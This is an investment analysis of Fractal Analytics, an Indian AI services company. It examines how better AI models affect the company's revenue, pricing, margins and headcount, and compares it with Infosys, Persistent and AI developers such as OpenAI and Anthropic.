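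Fractal's shares had fallen 10% even though its profit had risen. The offer valued the company at 70 times its FY25 profit, while the August price valued it at about 43 times its profit for the twelve months to June 2026. Investors were paying much less for each rupee of profit, which suggests they had become less confident about future growth.

Some of that confidence came back on 4 November, when Fractal reported its first $100 million quarter. The shares traded about 13% higher that day, according to another report by Moneycontrol Hindi.

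### The sell-off in technology services

At the end of January 2026, the AI developer Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work, covering tasks in fields including law, finance, marketing and data analysis. In the first days of February, investors around the world sold shares in companies that provide software or services for such tasks. Indian IT shares fell sharply on 4 February.

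Fractal had set its price band by the day before the sell-off and kept it when the offer opened on 9 February. The sell-off probably reduced demand for the shares, but it came too late to explain why Fractal cut the size of its offer. Zerodha's *Fractal Analytics*, a page that carries Reuters reports, links weaker sentiment towards Indian listings in 2026 to the sell-off and names Fractal among the recent listings.

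Investors seem to have grouped Fractal with the IT services firms. If they had treated it as an AI company the way they treat Anthropic, a more capable AI agent should have been good news for its shares. It is hard to be sure, because shares priced at 70 times earnings can fall for many other reasons.

Investors' confidence had not fully recovered by December. Business Today's *Nifty IT stocks need a rally of 3% 43%* (2026) reports that two of the companies in India's main IT index reached their highest prices in a year on 7 December. Others were as much as 30% below their highs and would have to rise by up to 43% to reach them. Infosys, one of the biggest, needed a 41% rise. Investors had evidently stopped selling the whole industry and begun to distinguish the firms they expected to gain from those they expected to lose.

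### Why better AI could shrink Fractal's revenue

The argument behind the sell-off is that as AI models improve, they do more of the work of analysts and engineers. Clients then buy fewer hours from outside firms, or have their own staff do the work with AI, so firms that charge for their people's time lose revenue.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI is taking over some of the work. On the May 2026 earnings call, Velamakanni estimated that AI would cut the effort of building software by roughly 90% (Fractal Analytics, 2026).

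AI still makes mistakes, which slows its replacement of services firms, and the mistakes compound when an agent works in many steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete ten steps without an error about 60% of the time. Velamakanni said in March that accuracy was holding back the use of AI in large companies, and that Fractal builds systems in which people approve or override the output. Clients therefore have a reason to ask for Fractal's help in designing these checks. But at 99% accuracy per step, the same agent succeeds about 90% of the time, so there will be less of this work as models improve.

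There is less evidence that clients are taking work in-house. Fractal's technology clients have the engineers to do this, and revenue from them fell, but on the May call Velamakanni gave three causes that had little to do with AI. A large telecoms client in the Asia-Pacific region had moved its business into a joint venture with another supplier and cut its work with Fractal to almost nothing. An enterprise software company was restructuring. A project for one of the Magnificent Seven had started late because the data wasn't ready.

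He also described another of the seven, which spent three months comparing platforms for AI agents and then chose Cogentiq for its marketing department, though it could surely have built its own. All these accounts come from management, and a client that had replaced Fractal with its own AI might not say so. Still, the known losses look like the ordinary risks of depending on large clients.

How fewer hours affect Fractal's revenue depends on the contract. Fractal earns 58% of its revenue from contracts priced by input, and on those, fewer hours mean less revenue unless the client orders other work.

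### Would cheaper work bring enough new orders?

Velamakanni's main reply is that clients will order far more software. He estimated in May that the world needs 1,000 times as much software as it has. If each piece took a tenth of the effort, there would still be 100 times as much work to do.

The arithmetic is right, but the 1,000 is a guess about what the world needs, not what companies will pay for. In July he told Fractal Analytics' investors that companies were raising their technology budgets from 4.5% of revenue to perhaps 6%, an increase of one-third. Fractal could win a larger share of those budgets, and he expects it to take money that now goes to advertising agencies, consultants and market researchers. But if budgets grow by a third, a hundredfold increase in work can't bring anything like a hundredfold increase in revenue.

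A weaker version of the argument is more believable. If AI halves the hours in a typical project, clients have to order twice as many projects to keep Fractal's revenue from hourly billing steady. If AI cuts the hours by 90%, they have to order ten times as many. Companies often buy much more of something when it gets cheaper. A manufacturer that used to pay for one pricing model, for example, might now want a new system for its whole pricing process. Velamakanni says such requests are already common, and that finance and personnel chiefs who were never clients before now ask for help.

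So far the extra orders have not made Fractal grow faster. He told analysts in March that revenue had grown by about 30% a year over the previous decade. It grew 19% in FY26, or 13% at constant exchange rates, and 10.3% at constant rates in the year to the September 2026 quarter. Tariffs and the trouble at a few technology clients explain part of the slowdown, and larger companies usually grow more slowly. But if cheaper AI had already set off a boom in orders, the revenue growth of a company this specialised should reflect it by now.

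### Who keeps the saving?

Fractal also replies that it can stop charging by the hour. Suppose it charges ₹10 crore for a project that costs it ₹5.4 crore, a gross margin of 46%, which is about its usual level. If AI halves the hours, the cost falls to ₹2.7 crore.

| | Price (₹ crore) | Cost (₹ crore) | Gross profit (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10.0 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Hourly contract | 5.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
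| Price for the result, unchanged | 10.0 | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| Price for the result, cut by 27% | 7.3 | 2.7 | 4.6 |

In this example, Fractal's gross profit falls by half if it bills by the hour, and rises by more than half if it charges the same price as before for the result. A client who knows that AI has made the work cheaper will ask for a discount at renewal, and a competitor may offer one. Fractal's gross profit ends up higher than before only if the discount is less than 27%.

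Velamakanni said in May that Fractal's gross margin is five to seven percentage points higher when it charges for outputs or outcomes than when it charges for inputs, and that licences earn a further 25 to 30 points. Part of the gap may come from the kind of project that suits each type of pricing, so moving every client to output pricing might not raise margins by as much.

On the same call he said that Fractal can use AI to modernise a client's technology for 50% to 75% less than other suppliers charge. That is a good way to win business from them, but it gives the client much of the saving. Fractal gains if AI lowers its own costs by even more and nobody else can match the offer for a while. In July he described the market as increasingly competitive.

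The pace of the change is also unclear. In May Velamakanni expected output, outcome and licence pricing to reach 60% of revenue in two to three years. By July he had shortened that to "the next few quarters". The share was then 42%, a couple of points higher than in May. Bhat said in March that contracts tied to the client's business results were still "quite limited".

### Fractal's headcount and margins

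If AI were replacing Fractal's staff, headcount should be falling or at least growing much more slowly than revenue. The figures in the table come from the price-band advertisement, except those for FY26, which come from later results.

| | Revenue growth | Headcount growth |
|---|---|---|
| FY24 | 11% | 10% |
| FY25 | 26% | 13% |
| Half-year to September 2025, against a year earlier | 20% | 20% |
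| FY26 | 19% | just over 10% |

Revenue grew faster than headcount in FY25 and FY26, but much of the FY26 gap comes from the weaker rupee rather than higher productivity. In dollars, revenue per employee has barely changed since FY25.

These figures don't support either side very well. The pessimists expect revenue to fall as AI does more of the work, but Fractal's revenue is still growing and the company is still hiring. The optimists expect each employee to bring in much more money, but that hasn't happened. One explanation is that AI has not yet changed most of Fractal's projects. Another is that its staff are already finishing more work and clients are paying less for each piece. Fractal could settle the question by publishing the average hours and price of comparable projects over several years.

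Gross margin gives a slightly better view. Bhat said that in FY26, more output-based contracts, higher prices and better productivity together added 2.18 percentage points to it, pay rises took away 3.04 points, and the weaker rupee added 1.79. So Fractal kept some of the gain from working more efficiently, but pay rises more than offset it. Without the weaker rupee, the margin would have fallen by almost a percentage point.

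### What happened at other services firms

Other Indian firms have had very different results in the same market. After the June 2026 quarter, Infosys cut its forecast for FY27 revenue growth to between 1.5% and 3%, according to a call summary on the trading platform Webull. Management blamed a weak economy, problems at particular clients and cancelled programmes, and reported softer prices and more competition. Infosys still won $3.6 billion of large contracts in the quarter, 61% of them new business, and plans to add 6,000 "frontier engineers". Clients are still buying outside help, but AI may have lowered the price.

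Zerodha's *Has AI broken the Indian IT model* says that some firms present AI's productivity gains as a discount they have to give clients, and others as a reason to charge more. Jayesh Sanghrajka, the finance chief of Infosys, took both positions on a single call about FY26. Zerodha also finds that Coforge's revenue is becoming less tied to headcount, a change one would expect to see first at an AI specialist.

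Persistent Systems, a diversified IT firm, has grown faster than Fractal. Its dollar revenue in the September 2026 quarter was 38% above its FY25 quarterly average, compared with 22% for Fractal, though acquisitions may account for some of the difference. An investor who chose Fractal over Persistent because of the "pure-play AI" label would have picked the slower-growing company.

### AI developers as partners and competitors

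Model developers pose a more direct threat because they also sell the service of installing their models. OpenAI and Anthropic both employ forward-deployed engineers, who do work similar to Fractal's and know about new models before anyone else.

In March, an analyst asked Velamakanni about competition from these companies. He expected some, but said they also need partners who can build on their general models. His test for Cogentiq was whether Fractal should be excited or scared when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a new model. He argued that it should be excited, because Cogentiq runs on top of the models and improves whenever they do. He cited Palantir as proof that a company can do well in that position.

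But Palantir sells software, and Fractal mostly doesn't. A better model also shortens the projects that bring in most of Fractal's revenue. And Fractal doesn't necessarily earn more when a client uses more AI, because clients pay the model's developer directly for each use, while Fractal charges a licence fee or a price for the result. If an AI agent handles twice as many customer enquiries, OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue from that client roughly doubles, but Fractal's may not change.

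For now, AI developers seem to be partnering with Fractal more than competing with it. Fractal expects partnerships, larger AI contracts and acquisitions to speed up its growth, according to Business Standard's *Fractal Analytics bets on large AI deals, partnerships to drive growth* (2026), though Velamakanni said in July that revenue from partnerships was still small. But a developer that introduces Fractal to a client can later offer to do the work itself, and would have most reason to do so for the largest and simplest projects. Fractal is probably safest in work that depends on a client's old databases and unwritten rules, because that work is slower and less profitable for a developer.

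### Does "AI company" tell an investor which way profits will move?

Better models generally bring OpenAI and Anthropic more use and more revenue, although competition can still wipe out the profit. A firm that charges only by the hour earns less from each project as models improve. Fractal is somewhere between the two, and a rough calculation shows how close it is to the point where better models would neither raise nor lower its revenue.

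For every ₹100 crore of revenue, Fractal prices about ₹58 crore by input and has direct costs of about ₹54 crore, mostly for staff. Suppose AI cuts the hours in every project by 20%, clients order nothing extra, and Fractal can immediately cut its direct costs by 20% too.

| ₹ crore | Revenue | Direct costs | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the saving | 100.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Today's mix (58% by input) | 88.4 | 43.2 | 45.2 |
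| Fractal's target (40% by input) | 92.0 | 43.2 | 48.8 |
| Fractal's target, other prices cut by 10% | 86.0 | 43.2 | 42.8 |

With today's contracts, gross profit barely changes. At Fractal's target, it rises by 6%, but it would fall by 7% if the company also cut its other prices by 10%. Revenue falls in all three cases, so Fractal would need new orders to maintain its revenue. The results would be worse if staff sat idle between projects and better if cheaper work brought in more clients.

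An investor can't get any of these numbers from the term "AI company". Two firms could both deserve the label, use the same models and serve the same clients, and one could gain from the next model while the other lost. The outcome depends on how each firm charges, how much of the saving its clients demand, and how fast it can find other paid work for its staff. Fractal now publishes how it charges. The best available guide to the other two is its gross margin at constant exchange rates, which slipped in both FY26 and the June 2026 quarter.
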